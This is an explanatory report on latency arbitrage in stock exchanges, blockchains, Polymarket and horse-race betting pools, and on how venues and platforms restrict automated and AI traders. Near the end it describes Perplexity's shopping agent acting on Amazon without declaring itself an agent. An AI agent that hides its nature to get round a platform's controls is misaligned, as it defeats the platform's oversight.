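Budish and colleagues studied prices from 2005 to 2011 for S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. The two prices moved together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour, but over a millisecond the relationship disappeared. When the prices briefly fell out of line, a fast trader could buy whichever was too cheap and sell the other.

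*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero 2015), a research summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet the profit from each one stayed about the same. Firms had to become roughly fourteen times faster to earn what they had earned before. If their competition had been moving prices and shrinking the edge, the profit from each opportunity should have fallen.

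In 2010 a private company opened a $300 million cable that cut the time to send a message between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13. Romero reports that trading firms may have paid up to $300,000 a month to use it, and that within a few years they were moving to microwave towers and lasers. Budish and colleagues estimated that trading the futures against the fund was worth about $75 million a year. Twenty firms paying the highest reported fee would have spent $72 million a year, although they would have used the cable for other trades too.

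### What failed orders revealed in London

A single pair of investments can't show how much latency arbitrage costs a whole market. Ordinary exchange data don't help much, because they record only orders that changed the list of available offers. They leave out orders that arrived too late, so they can't show whether the winner was racing anyone.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, avoided this problem by using 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain the messages, which covered the 350 largest UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

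The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same offer at nearly the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed. They defined "nearly the same time" as less than the exchange's response time, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), plus the 29 microseconds that the fastest traders needed to react. If a second message arrived within that time, its sender could not have been responding to the first, so both participants must have been reacting to something else, such as a price change on another market.

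The study found 537 races a day for the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest UK companies, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, no more than about four such coincidences a day would be expected. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost, because small random delays inside the exchange's systems let another overtake it. Races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded in FTSE 100 shares.

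Six firms made up more than 80% of both the winners and the losers, so they mostly raced each other. But traders outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers taken in races, and they tried to cancel in time in only about 8% of cases. About 90% of races ended with somebody taking the offer, so owners rarely cancelled first.

The average race was worth only about £2. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value of trading outside races, which in theory bears the cost. At half a basis point, the cost is 50p on a £10,000 purchase and £500,000 a year for a pension fund that trades £10 billion of shares annually.

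That is still a substantial part of the cost of trading. Investors paid an average of just over 3 basis points to trade, measured as the gap between their price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. Removing the 0.53 basis points would lower that cost by about 17%. Aquilina and colleagues also report that races make up about a third of the spread, but that figure includes the full price movement against the owner of an offer, while the 17% includes only what is left after the winner has paid the spread.

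The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Maximum gap between messages | Races per FTSE 100 stock per day | Share of value traded, all 350 companies | Race profits as a share of all trading | Estimated fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 basis points | 7% |
| Main method (about 200 microseconds on average) | 537 | 21% | 0.42 basis points | 17% |
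| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 basis points | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 basis points | 42% |

A short time window misses races that include slightly slower firms, but a long one may count traders who were responding to each other rather than to the same news.

Aquilina and colleagues then applied the 0.42 figure to the value of shares traded on exchanges around the world in 2018, which gives annual race profits of $4.8 billion. The shortest and longest windows in the table give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. The widely quoted estimate of about $5 billion a year assumes that other stock markets resemble London in the autumn of 2015. In the United States, the same share trades on many exchanges, so a price can go out of date in more places. The estimate also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds.

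The $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, not what they spend to win it. The two should be close if entry is free, but *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) points out that spending on speed in ordinary markets is private. Six firms dominate in London, which is a reason to doubt that entry is completely free, though an expensive race can support only a few firms even if it is.

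More recent data from other markets are harder to interpret. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found trades only microseconds apart on CME, the Chicago exchange group where the S&P 500 futures trade. Races are the paper's leading explanation, but this can't be confirmed because CME's public data leave out failed attempts to trade. The exchange's handling of orders could also bunch trades together.

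Fast traders can also profit from some out-of-date prices without a race to cancel. Dark pools are private trading venues that hide orders, and many set their prices by copying a public exchange. If the copy is late, a fast trader knows which side of the trade is better. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of dark-pool trades at out-of-date prices. In the United States in 2015 and 2016, the shared public price feed delivered a new price about 1,100 microseconds after the exchange issued it, while firms that bought the exchanges' own feeds had it within tens of microseconds. The public feed has since become faster.

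### The case for fast traders

Computers have made trading cheaper overall, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge, although most of the improvement seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a 2011 paper by Hendershott and colleagues, who found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. A market maker that can update its prices quickly loses less to traders who exploit outdated ones, so it can offer everyone better prices.

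Speed helps both makers, the firms that post offers, and takers, the firms that accept them. Older research often measured the two together. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) separated them using Nasdaq records from 2009, which show whether a high-frequency firm was the maker or the taker in each trade. They trained a model to estimate each kind of activity from public data and applied it to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023.

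A one-standard-deviation increase in fast making was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in fast taking was associated with 38% higher spreads. Fast taking was also associated with less research before earnings announcements, and fast making with more, judging by how much of the news was already in the price. During the COVID-19 crisis, when spreads widened sharply, the link between fast making and lower spreads became stronger.

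These are associations, and cause may run both ways. Fast market makers may prefer stocks that are already cheap to trade, and takers may go where prices are volatile. Ibikunle and colleagues tried to allow for this but put more weight on the direction of the results than on their exact size. The model was trained on 2009 data, so its estimates for later years could also be inaccurate, although a similar model for Paris stocks worked as well in 2017 as in 2010.

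The evidence for and against fast trading conflicts less than it seems to, because it covers different activities. Hendershott and colleagues measured all algorithmic trading, most of which doesn't involve races. Ibikunle and colleagues measured fast taking, which includes races but also trades based on a forecast that nobody else has made. Aquilina and colleagues counted only contested offers. Fast market making may therefore have lowered the cost of trading, even if that cost would be lower still without races.

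The same firm may both take other traders' offers in races and supply offers that others take. In London, two of the six leading firms supplied more in races than they took, while the other four took about five times as much as they supplied. Even the six leaders lost an average of 1.7 basis points when somebody took one of their offers in a race, only slightly less than the 1.9 that slower firms lost.

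Races correct prices because taking an outdated offer removes it from the market. But if the owner was about to cancel the offer anyway, the race corrects the price only a few microseconds earlier. Investors gain very little from that, and they pay for it through wider spreads.

### Races on blockchains, where losers leave a record

Blockchains, the shared public records on which many cryptocurrencies run, provide newer evidence because they show failed attempts, which cost money. Several networks process transactions before recording them on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Random delays on these networks make a slightly better connection less useful, so traders send many copies of the same order, hoping one arrives first, and pay a fee for each copy that fails.

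In 2025 one such network, Arbitrum, began to auction the right to a 200-millisecond head start, one minute at a time. Capponi and Zhu found that duplicate orders then fell and Arbitrum's revenue rose relative to similar networks. Traders were evidently willing to pay for priority in whatever form was available.

The bidders did not pay the full value of the head starts, however. *TimeBoost* (2025) counted about 43,000 of these auctions. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini, won 97% of them, paying about $579,000 in total for head starts that earned an estimated $1.07 million or $2.14 million, depending on how the estimate filters their trades. The winner paid only the second-highest bid, so with few serious rivals the price could stay well below what the head start was worth. If ordinary exchanges have equally few competitors, some of the $5 billion may also be profit rather than spending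 on speed.

Where entry is cheap, new competitors can arrive quickly. *To Wait or To Probe* (2026) studied programs that look for price differences on Base, another network of this kind. When a group of new tokens became popular, the number of active programs rose from about 25 to 47. As the opportunity faded, the value the surviving programs captured per attempt fell from $1.98 to $0.32. This opportunity depended on brief enthusiasm for particular tokens, so it ended too soon to support a long race.

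### When a race follows instead of decay

A race can continue for years when winning once doesn't prevent the next opportunity. Taking the market maker's offer at $100.01 corrects one price, but the futures will move again and the fund's price will lag again. The exchange will keep rewarding the fastest trader until it replaces its first-come, first-served rule, for example by collecting orders over a short interval and processing them together.

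A race also requires competitors to largely agree on what a share is worth. If their estimates differ, a firm can still win through better research. In a race, the news is public and its meaning is obvious, so a firm can improve its chances only by acting sooner. Being faster does not increase the winner's profit, which depends on how far the price jumped and how many shares were on offer.

Many edges fall between the two cases. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) looked for indirect currency conversions on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, between 2017 and 2023. In the paper's example, one bitcoin buys either 30 ether or 582,012 dogecoin. Selling the dogecoin at 0.000052 ether each yields 30.26 ether, about 0.9% more than the direct trade before fees.

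Traders who used this method became faster, cutting the gap between their two trades to 10 milliseconds or less. The profit per conversion also fell, unlike the profit on the S&P 500 trade. Nemmi and colleagues estimate that 402 million conversions earned $31.2 million after fees, or about 8 cents each. They suggest that prices on the exchange had become better aligned, which would reduce profits regardless of traders' speed. Because the public data don't identify traders, they had to infer which trades belonged together, and they deliberately left out many failed attempts.

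To a single firm, falling behind in a race can look the same as the opportunity decaying. In the earlier example, a firm that keeps its $400,000 connection after the others upgrade goes from winning $417,000 a year to winning nothing, even though the total prize hasn't changed. One firm's advantage can therefore have a much shorter half-life than the opportunity itself.

AI agents built on language models are far too slow for the races in London. A model that needs one second to answer takes more than 12,000 times as long as the average race, which lasted 79 microseconds. Such agents could help people design faster programs, but they are more likely to race each other over events that require some interpretation, such as company news. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) simulated a slower contest of this kind, using second-by-second prices and a profit that shrank as the agent took longer to respond.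 Smaller models answered sooner, but they often misread price patterns, and their bad decisions cancelled out the benefit of speed. Speed alone will not decide who wins while models differ in how well they interpret news, but it will if they all come to interpret it equally well.

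## How exchanges and racetracks change their rules against automated traders

Unlike a single trading firm, an exchange or racetrack can end a speed race, because it sets the rules for everyone who trades or bets there.

### Three ways to shrink an edge

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose news raises an event's probability from 50% to 52% while somebody is still offering shares at 50 cents. A fast trader who buys them expects to make 2 cents a share.

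The venue can charge a fee to takers, the traders who accept existing offers. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens is offered at 50 cents, and news raises the event's probability to 52%. Without a fee, buying the share earns 2 cents on average. A 3-cent fee turns that into a 1-cent loss, so the trader would not buy. But if the news had raised the probability to 60%, the trader would still make 7 cents on average after the fee. A fee removes small edges but only reduces large ones, and takers without any edge have to pay it too.

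A venue can instead make speed less useful. If it holds every taker's order for a quarter of a second, the maker has that long to withdraw an outdated offer, however wrong the price is. Processing orders in batches rather than first come, first served has a similar effect.

A venue can also limit how many orders a trader sends or how late the orders can arrive. The trader may still have an edge on each bet, but has to place fewer bets or rely on older information.

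### How bots used Polymarket's slow prices

Polymarket is a prediction market that records its trades on a blockchain. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) reports that in September 2025 it began offering bets on how cryptocurrency prices would move over the next 15 minutes. In the Bitcoin version, an "up" share pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the 15 minutes higher than it started.

Bitcoin's price moves first on the large cryptocurrency exchanges, and Polymarket's odds follow after a short delay. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes bots that watched for this delay when the odds were close to even. Suppose "up" and "down" shares each cost 50 cents, and a jump in Bitcoin raises the chance of "up" to 55%. A bot buys 100 "up" shares for $50 from a maker still offering them at the old price, then sells them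 for $55 once the odds catch up. One wallet reportedly made thousands of such trades in a month and almost always won.

The bots had good reason to prefer even odds, because a small move can change which side is likely to win when Bitcoin is close to its starting price. The same move hardly changes the odds once one side is almost certain to win, so seeing it first gains them little.

### The fee of January 2026

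In the first week of January 2026, Polymarket began charging takers in the 15-minute markets. The table of charges in Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* fits this formula, where C is the number of shares and p is their price:

fee = 0.25 × C × p × [p(1 − p)]²

The stake is C × p, so the fee as a share of the stake is 0.25 × [p(1 − p)]². This share peaks at 1.56% when the price is 50 cents and falls almost to zero near 0 and $1. Chepkova gives a peak of about 3.15%, probably based on an example that DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets* repeated. In that example, the fee on 100 shares at 50 cents is $1.56, or 3.1% of the $50 stake, but Polymarket's table lists a fee of only $0.78.

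A taker who holds the shares to the end breaks even when the true probability equals the price plus the fee per share. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) also adds the fee to the price for Polymarket's political markets. The table shows the January fee and two later fees that use the simpler formula C × rate × p(1 − p).

| Fee on short-term Bitcoin markets | Fee on 100 shares at $0.50 | Break-even probability | Fee on 100 shares at $0.99 | Break-even probability |
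|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $0.78 | 50.78% | $0.002 | 99.002% |
| Until 20 November 2026 (rate 0.07) | $1.75 | 51.75% | $0.07 | 99.07% |
| Since 20 November 2026 (rate 0.05) | $1.25 | 51.25% | $0.05 | 99.05% |

In the example with a 55% chance of "up," the January fee leaves the bot with $4.22 of its $5 gain. If the bot also acts as a taker when it sells at 55 cents, it pays another $0.84 and keeps $3.38. Near even odds, a bot that pays the fee twice needs the price to move about 1.6 cents before it makes a profit.

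With the fee, traders could therefore still profit from the larger delays but not from the smallest ones. Chepkova says the fee exceeded the typical profit on these trades, but bases that comparison on a fee twice as high as the one in Polymarket's table.

The January fee had almost no effect on trades at 99 cents. A bot that knew the outcome was already settled could buy 100 shares for $99, collect $100 and pay a fee of about a quarter of a cent. The later formulas raise the fee to only 5% to 7% of that $1 profit.

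### Payments to makers and later changes

Polymarket began paying the fees to makers on 9 January. It passed on all of them through 11 January and 20% after that. Each maker's payment depended on how many of its offers other traders accepted. In the example, the maker loses $5 to the bot, and 20% of the $0.78 fee is about 16 cents. The payments cover little of such losses, though makers also receive them on trades with people who have no edge.

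DeFi Rate quotes traders who expected bots to switch from taking offers to posting them. This switch would probably help other customers, since fast market making tends to coincide with lower spreads.

The fee soon spread beyond the markets where bots had exploited slow prices. Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) shows that it covered the new five-minute markets from their launch on 12 February, newly created crypto markets of every length from 6 March, and most other subjects from 30 March. By then the fee had become an important source of revenue. Polymarket had collected $23.7 million in fees in 83 days, and Armani estimates that 20% to 25% of this went to makers.

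Since 20 November, Polymarket has paid makers up to 15% of the fees from their trades, depending on their trading volume. It also refunds between 10% and 60% of the fee to takers in its higher reward tiers. At even odds, a 60% refund would cut the fee for taking 100 shares from $1.25 to 50 cents, before an adjustment for price. If the busiest bots qualify, they will pay lower fees than casual traders.

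Polymarket has also changed its order delays several times. It once held takers' orders in crypto markets for 500 milliseconds. According to MEXC, it removed this delay in February 2026 without an announcement. *How to build a Polymarket trading bot (after new rules edition)*, by NinE X, dates the change to about 18 February. By June the delay was 250 milliseconds. Polymarket cut it to 50 milliseconds on 17 August and raised it to 150 on 4 September.

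A delay can create a new edge if takers can cancel while they wait. A bot could send an order as soon as Bitcoin moved, watch the price for a quarter of a second, and cancel if Bitcoin moved back. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* reports that from 5 June takers could no longer cancel during the delay. It also says bots had been submitting and cancelling orders to find out what others were willing to trade.

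Delays also hurt ordinary customers. While a casual taker's order waits, the maker can withdraw the offer, so the taker may not get the price on the screen.

Polymarket doesn't seem to have wanted fewer bots overall. Its limit on each trader rose from an average of five orders a second over ten minutes in May 2025 to 200 by June 2026. Makers need to replace their offers whenever prices move, so a strict limit would have made them slower to correct outdated prices.

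### What the measurements of bots cover

Armani estimated that between 15 February and 15 March 2026, bots accounted for 55% of trading volume in the five-minute markets, 62% in the 15-minute markets, 45% in hourly markets and 31% in longer ones. Armani classified only takers. The most active group of bots made at least 10,000 trades over 20 or more days and at least 20 different hours of the day, and the rest made at least 1,000 trades over 10 or more days.

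This method could count a very active person as a bot, and it misses programs that trade less often. In the five-minute markets, another 40% of volume came from frequent traders who fell below the thresholds, and Armani suspects that many of them were partly automated. Casual and regular traders made up only 4% to 5% of volume in the five- and 15-minute markets.

Bots were therefore still the largest group of takers more than a month after the fee began. But Armani's figures don't include a comparable period before the fee, and Polymarket removed the 500-millisecond delay just as the measurements began. The fee may have discouraged some bots while the end of the delay attracted others.

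*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that arbitrage traders made $39,587,585 on Polymarket in markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. None of that money came from the short-term crypto markets, which did not exist yet.

The estimate also measures a different edge. If "yes" shares cost 55 cents and "no" shares 42 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Such trades on a single yes-or-no question earned about $10.6 million. Trades in markets with several possible outcomes, such as an election with many candidates, earned another $29 million, and combining related markets earned less than $0.1 million.

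Speed mattered less for these trades than for those in the 15-minute markets. Saguillo and colleagues counted a trader's purchases as one arbitrage if they were made within about an hour of each other, so some traders may have bought the two sides for unrelated reasons. Ten accounts made about a fifth of the total, and the researchers thought the biggest traders behaved like bots.

Neither study can show whether the January fee reduced bots' profits. Armani measured volume, and Saguillo and colleagues' data end nine months before the fee began.

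### A rule change with profits measured before and after

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) compared profits before and after another Polymarket rule change. The five-minute Bitcoin market originally paid out according to the price at a single moment. A trader could buy "up" shares, then buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting level. The trader might lose money on the Bitcoin but make more on the shares.

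After the market opened, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds before each payout. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the two sides were almost even as at other times. Part of the price movement then reversed within ten seconds, which suggests the traders were not reacting to real news.

Dai and colleagues treated a five-minute period as manipulated if the trading at its end was among the most unusual 10%. In normal periods, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning shortly before the end lost 1% of the time. Such a side lost 34% of the time when a large push ran against it. Over two months, 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 wallets broke even in the other periods.

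The researchers published these results on 30 June 2026. On 7 August Polymarket began using the average price over the last 30 seconds, and a week later it extended the period to 60 seconds. If a trader pushes Bitcoin's price up by $30 for the last ten seconds, the 60-second average rises by only $5.

In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets that met the researchers' definition of a manipulator made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked wallets that made money in the earlier period. Manipulators could also have moved to new wallets. But the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared too, and the winner no longer changed more often in periods with a push than in normal ones. Together, these results are good evidence that averaging the price removed the edge.

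Polymarket's fee did not have this effect, even though it applied to the five-minute market from the start. At under 1% of the payout, it was too small to deter someone who could turn a near-certain loss into a win.

### Why a shared betting pool is different

Racetracks face a similar problem with computer-assisted wagering, in which a team's software estimates each horse's chances and places hundreds of bets in seconds. In most American horse racing, bettors' money goes into a shared pool rather than to a bookmaker. The track keeps a percentage, and the winners share the rest. The payout depends on everyone's bets, so it isn't final until betting closes.

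Suppose bettors have put $10,000 into a pool, $2,000 of it on one horse, and the track keeps 20%. If the horse wins, its backers share $8,000, or $4.00 for each dollar they bet. If the horse has a 30% chance of winning, each dollar bet on it returns $1.20 on average, an edge of 20%.

Just before betting closes, a computer team adds $250 on the same horse. The payout falls to $3.64, and everyone's edge on that horse drops to 9.3%. The team expects to make about $23. The earlier backers expect to receive $213 less. Most of that goes to people who bet on other horses, because the team's $250 adds to the pool they win if its horse loses. Unlike the earlier backers, the team knew almost exactly what the horse would pay when it chose its stake.

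A bookmaker who sold the earlier bettors odds of 4.00 would still have to pay those odds and bear the loss itself, so it might restrict the team's account. The track keeps its 20% whoever wins, and computer teams are among its largest customers. TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* says these teams also typically receive large rebates, so they can profit even from bets that would otherwise lose slightly. A track has a reason to act only when other customers are so frustrated that they may bet less.

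### New York's limits on computer betting

In 2021 the New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the state's main thoroughbred tracks, barred computer teams from betting on the winner of a race in the last two minutes before the scheduled start. *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026) announced a one-minute cutoff for the other betting pools. The rule began on 5 February 2026, but NYRA suspended most of it the next day for work on the betting system (Hegarty, 2026, *NYRA temporarily suspends CAW restrictions*). The rule took lasting effect on 11 February.

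The cutoff leaves ordinary customers more time than its name suggests. It applies when the clock changes from two minutes to one, with 1 minute 59 seconds left. Races also often start a little late while the horses enter the gate. TrueNicks estimates that ordinary customers have about three minutes after the cutoff.

NYRA defines computer betting as more than six bets a second, so a team can keep betting if it slows down. Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that quite a few teams do. The limit is much stricter for complicated bets than for simple ones. In a ten-horse race, a team making six bets a second could cover all 90 possible exactas (bets on which horses will finish first and second, in order) in 15 seconds, but covering all 720 possible orders for the first three places would take two minutes.

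The cutoff also doesn't limit the size of a bet. Hegarty reports that on the day the rule began, one computer team placed three win bets totaling $206,700 on a race about a minute before the older cutoff, and all three lost.

Odds have since moved much less just before races start. NYRA and an industry security body developed a measure of the average change in each horse's odds. In the exacta pools, it fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 between 11 February and late May. The remaining teams now place most of their bets just before the cutoff, so other customers can see how those bets affect the odds and respond.

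A drop of more than half, soon after the rule took effect, is hard to attribute to chance. But January alone is a short baseline, and NYRA measured its own policy without a comparison track. Some of the drop may also have come from computer teams betting less rather than betting earlier. Their share of all money bet fell from 20–22% to 12–13%, mostly because two of the roughly 20 teams stopped betting in the pools.

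### What the limits cost

NYRA's total betting turnover fell by 23.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Computer betting accounted for only about five percentage points of the drop, according to Daily Racing Form, so most of it had other causes. Bad weather forced NYRA to cancel nine days of racing, and many of the replacement dates moved a weekend programme to a weekday or the reverse. The new rule was in force for only about half of the quarter.

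The cost is clearer over the longer period from 11 February to 28 May, when computer betting fell by 48.4% and other betting by 2.6%, according to Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*. If computer teams had previously accounted for 21% of turnover, the total fell by about 12%, and computer teams were responsible for more than four-fifths of the drop. NYRA's revenue probably fell by a smaller percentage, because it no longer had to support rebates on the missing bets.

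So far, ordinary customers have not replaced that money. NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, sees signs that bigger non-computer bettors are returning, and says ordinary betting has grown in the win pools since the 2021 cutoff. He calls the lost revenue an investment, but a few months of results, mostly from outside NYRA's main season, can't show whether it will pay off.

They also can't show whether ordinary customers lose less. O'Rourke said NYRA wanted steadier odds and was not concerned with who wins. The cutoff removes a team's advantage of betting last, but a team that estimates the horses' chances better than the public can still profit by betting two minutes earlier.

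### How a batch auction ends a race

Stock exchanges could adopt a more thorough remedy, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to anyone. It then finds a single price at which the most buyers and sellers can trade, and executes every trade in the batch at that price.

In the earlier example of six firms racing, the maker had only a one-in-six chance of cancelling an outdated offer in time. In a batch auction, the maker's cancellation counts if it arrives before the interval ends. If the maker fails to cancel, the other five firms have to outbid one another, and the price rises almost to the fund's new value. The maker then receives most of the money that the fastest firm would have made.

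Being faster still helps if the news arrives at the very end of an interval. But when the interval is a tenth of a second, a firm that is ten microseconds faster than the market maker gains from its speed in only about one in 10,000 cases, so an expensive connection brings a poor return.

### The evidence on batch auctions

*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) reviews research on batch auctions. The auctions reduced trading costs in laboratory experiments and computer simulations. A study of British shares found that trading in short auctions rose when latency arbitrage increased, which suggests that slower traders used the auctions to avoid it.

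Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in March 2020, which lets researchers compare the two systems across a whole market. Riccò and Wang found that spreads were lower under the auctions, but people also traded less. The pandemic was widening spreads around the world at the time of the switch, so a simple comparison of the two periods would make the auctions look better than they were.

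Batch auctions can also create problems, because traders have to wait and can't be sure their orders will go through. Some models suggest that the best interval between auctions is around half a second. Eibelshäuser and Smetak describe a less obvious problem that arises when some traders have private information.

In their example, one or two people will buy in the next auction, with equal probability. Each purchase signals good news, so the asset is worth 1 if one person buys and 2 if two do. A seller with two units could offer them at 1 and 2 and break even. But the seller does better by offering the first unit at 1.50, which earns 0.50 if only one person buys and nothing if two do.

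A rival would lose money on average by undercutting that offer, so the original seller can keep charging too much. Suppose the rival offers a unit at 1.40. If one person buys, the rival makes 0.40. If two people buy, both pay the higher of the two lowest offers, 1.50, for units worth 2, so the rival loses 0.50. Its average loss is 0.05. In a continuous market, the rival could raise its price after seeing the first purchase.

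Eibelshäuser and Smetak conclude that investors can pay more under batch auctions than under continuous trading when trading is frequent and much of it comes from informed traders. To fix this, they propose letting sellers make each offer depend on how many buyers turn up. The case for batch auctions is therefore strongest where the main danger is public news, as when traders race to exploit price gaps between index futures and funds.

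In January 2019, short auctions handled only about 1.5% of European share trading. One explanation, from a 2020 paper by Budish and colleagues, is that exchanges have little reason to end the race for speed among traders because they earn money from it by selling fast data and space beside their computers.

### The Poisoned Apple effect

A rule change usually helps some traders and hurts others. Polymarket's fee, for example, moved money from takers to makers. Traders can therefore gain by influencing which rules a venue or regulator chooses. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* that one side could sometimes do this by releasing an AI model that nobody ends up using. They call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

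In their model, two parties, Alice and Bob, each pick an AI model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the agents can exchange messages and how many rounds they have. For each set of rules, the regulator predicts which AI models Alice and Bob will pick, assuming that neither could do better by switching alone. It then adopts the rules with the fairest predicted result.

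One of their examples works as follows:

1. With four models available, the fairest rules give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00.
2. Alice releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976.
3. The regulator switches to different rules, under which fairness is 0.990.
4. Under the new rules neither party wants the fifth model, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

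The regulator has made the best available choice each time, and Alice has still gained at Bob's expense. If the regulator refused to change the rules, the fairness score would be lower, at 0.976.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often this happens using records of about 80,000 simulated bargaining, trade and persuasion games between 13 language models. They made more than 50,000 comparisons of results with and without an added model. Many additions helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the rules had changed and neither party used the new model.

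A limited power to ban models made the problem worse. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the share of such cases rose from 25.0% to 40.6% when the regulator could ban one model. One possible reason is that the regulator had already used its ban on another model, and banning the new one would have brought the old one back. The problem eventually became less common as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

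These are simulated games, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim that anyone has used the trick in a real market. Their regulator can calculate the result of every possible set of rules and switches whenever another scores slightly higher. NYRA, by contrast, took more than four years to extend its 2021 cutoff to other pools. Someone trying to influence a regulator that slow would have to pay for the new model long before knowing whether the rules would change.

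## How platforms identify and exclude AI agents

A platform can enforce a restriction on one participant only if it recognises that participant when they return. It doesn't need to know who is trading to enforce a fee or a cutoff time, because those apply to everyone.

Failing to recognize a returning customer can be expensive. In the earlier example, a bookmaker that watches closing line value needs about 45 bets to identify a customer with a 3% edge. If those bets are $1,000 each, it expects to lose $1,350 on them, and the same amount again each time it mistakes that customer for a new one.

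### What a platform can recognise

AI agents make recognition harder because the number of agents need not match the number of customers.

| Restriction tied to | When one model serves many customers | When one customer runs many agents |
|---|---|---|
| A verified person | Separates the customers, but doesn't show that one model is making all their decisions | Covers every agent, provided that each is linked to its owner |
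| A payment account | Separates customers only if each pays from their own account | Misses agents that pay from another account |
| A device | May block all the customers at once if the agent runs on its maker's servers | Misses agents that run on other machines |
| A declared software agent | Blocks honest and abusive customers alike | Misses the customer's other agents |
| A pattern of behaviour | May mistake many customers for one | May mistake one customer for several |

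Suppose a million people use the same shopping agent and 10,000 of them use it to make false refund claims. Blocking the agent stops the false claims but also turns away 990,000 honest customers. Blocking only the 10,000 dishonest users is fairer, but the platform has to work out which accounts are theirs.

When customers use the same AI model, their accounts' behaviour is an especially unreliable guide to who controls the accounts. Barton and colleagues' cryptocurrency agents crowded into the same token while acting for many different owners, and a platform looking for coordinated accounts could easily have mistaken them for one person's network.

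### What Amazon asks of agents

Websites have traditionally relied on programs to identify themselves. A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, which names the software. A site can list programs by name in a file called robots.txt and ask them to stay away. Amazon added AI bots from several large technology companies to its list in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. But compliance is voluntary, and a site has to know a program's name to list it.

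Amazon has since put the requirement into its contracts. According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, software that uses Amazon's services and acts with some autonomy must identify itself as an agent in its user-agent string, must not imitate a human, and must answer truthfully when a page checks whether the visitor is an agent. ConductAtlas lists the clause as unique among 352 platforms.

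A similar rule applies to businesses that sell through Amazon. *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* requires their agents to identify themselves, follow a new Agent Policy and stop using Amazon's services on request. Sellers replied that the term "automated software" might include the ordinary programs they use to collect orders and send tracking numbers. One asked whether a service that claims reimbursements for sellers would count as an agent.

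Under these rules, an agent that identifies itself does not gain a right to stay. It may only make itself easier to exclude.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser runs on the user's computer and can use the user's Amazon account, so Amazon can't tell from the device or the account that an agent is shopping.

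Before Perplexity released its assistant, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Judge Smith (2026) later explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an agent was active. With that string, Amazon could have blocked the assistant while still letting its users shop for themselves.

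Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping tool in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon's complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), described Perplexity's conduct as a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick." Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and, according to Customer Experience Dive, claimed that Amazon does not believe in people's "right to hire labor."

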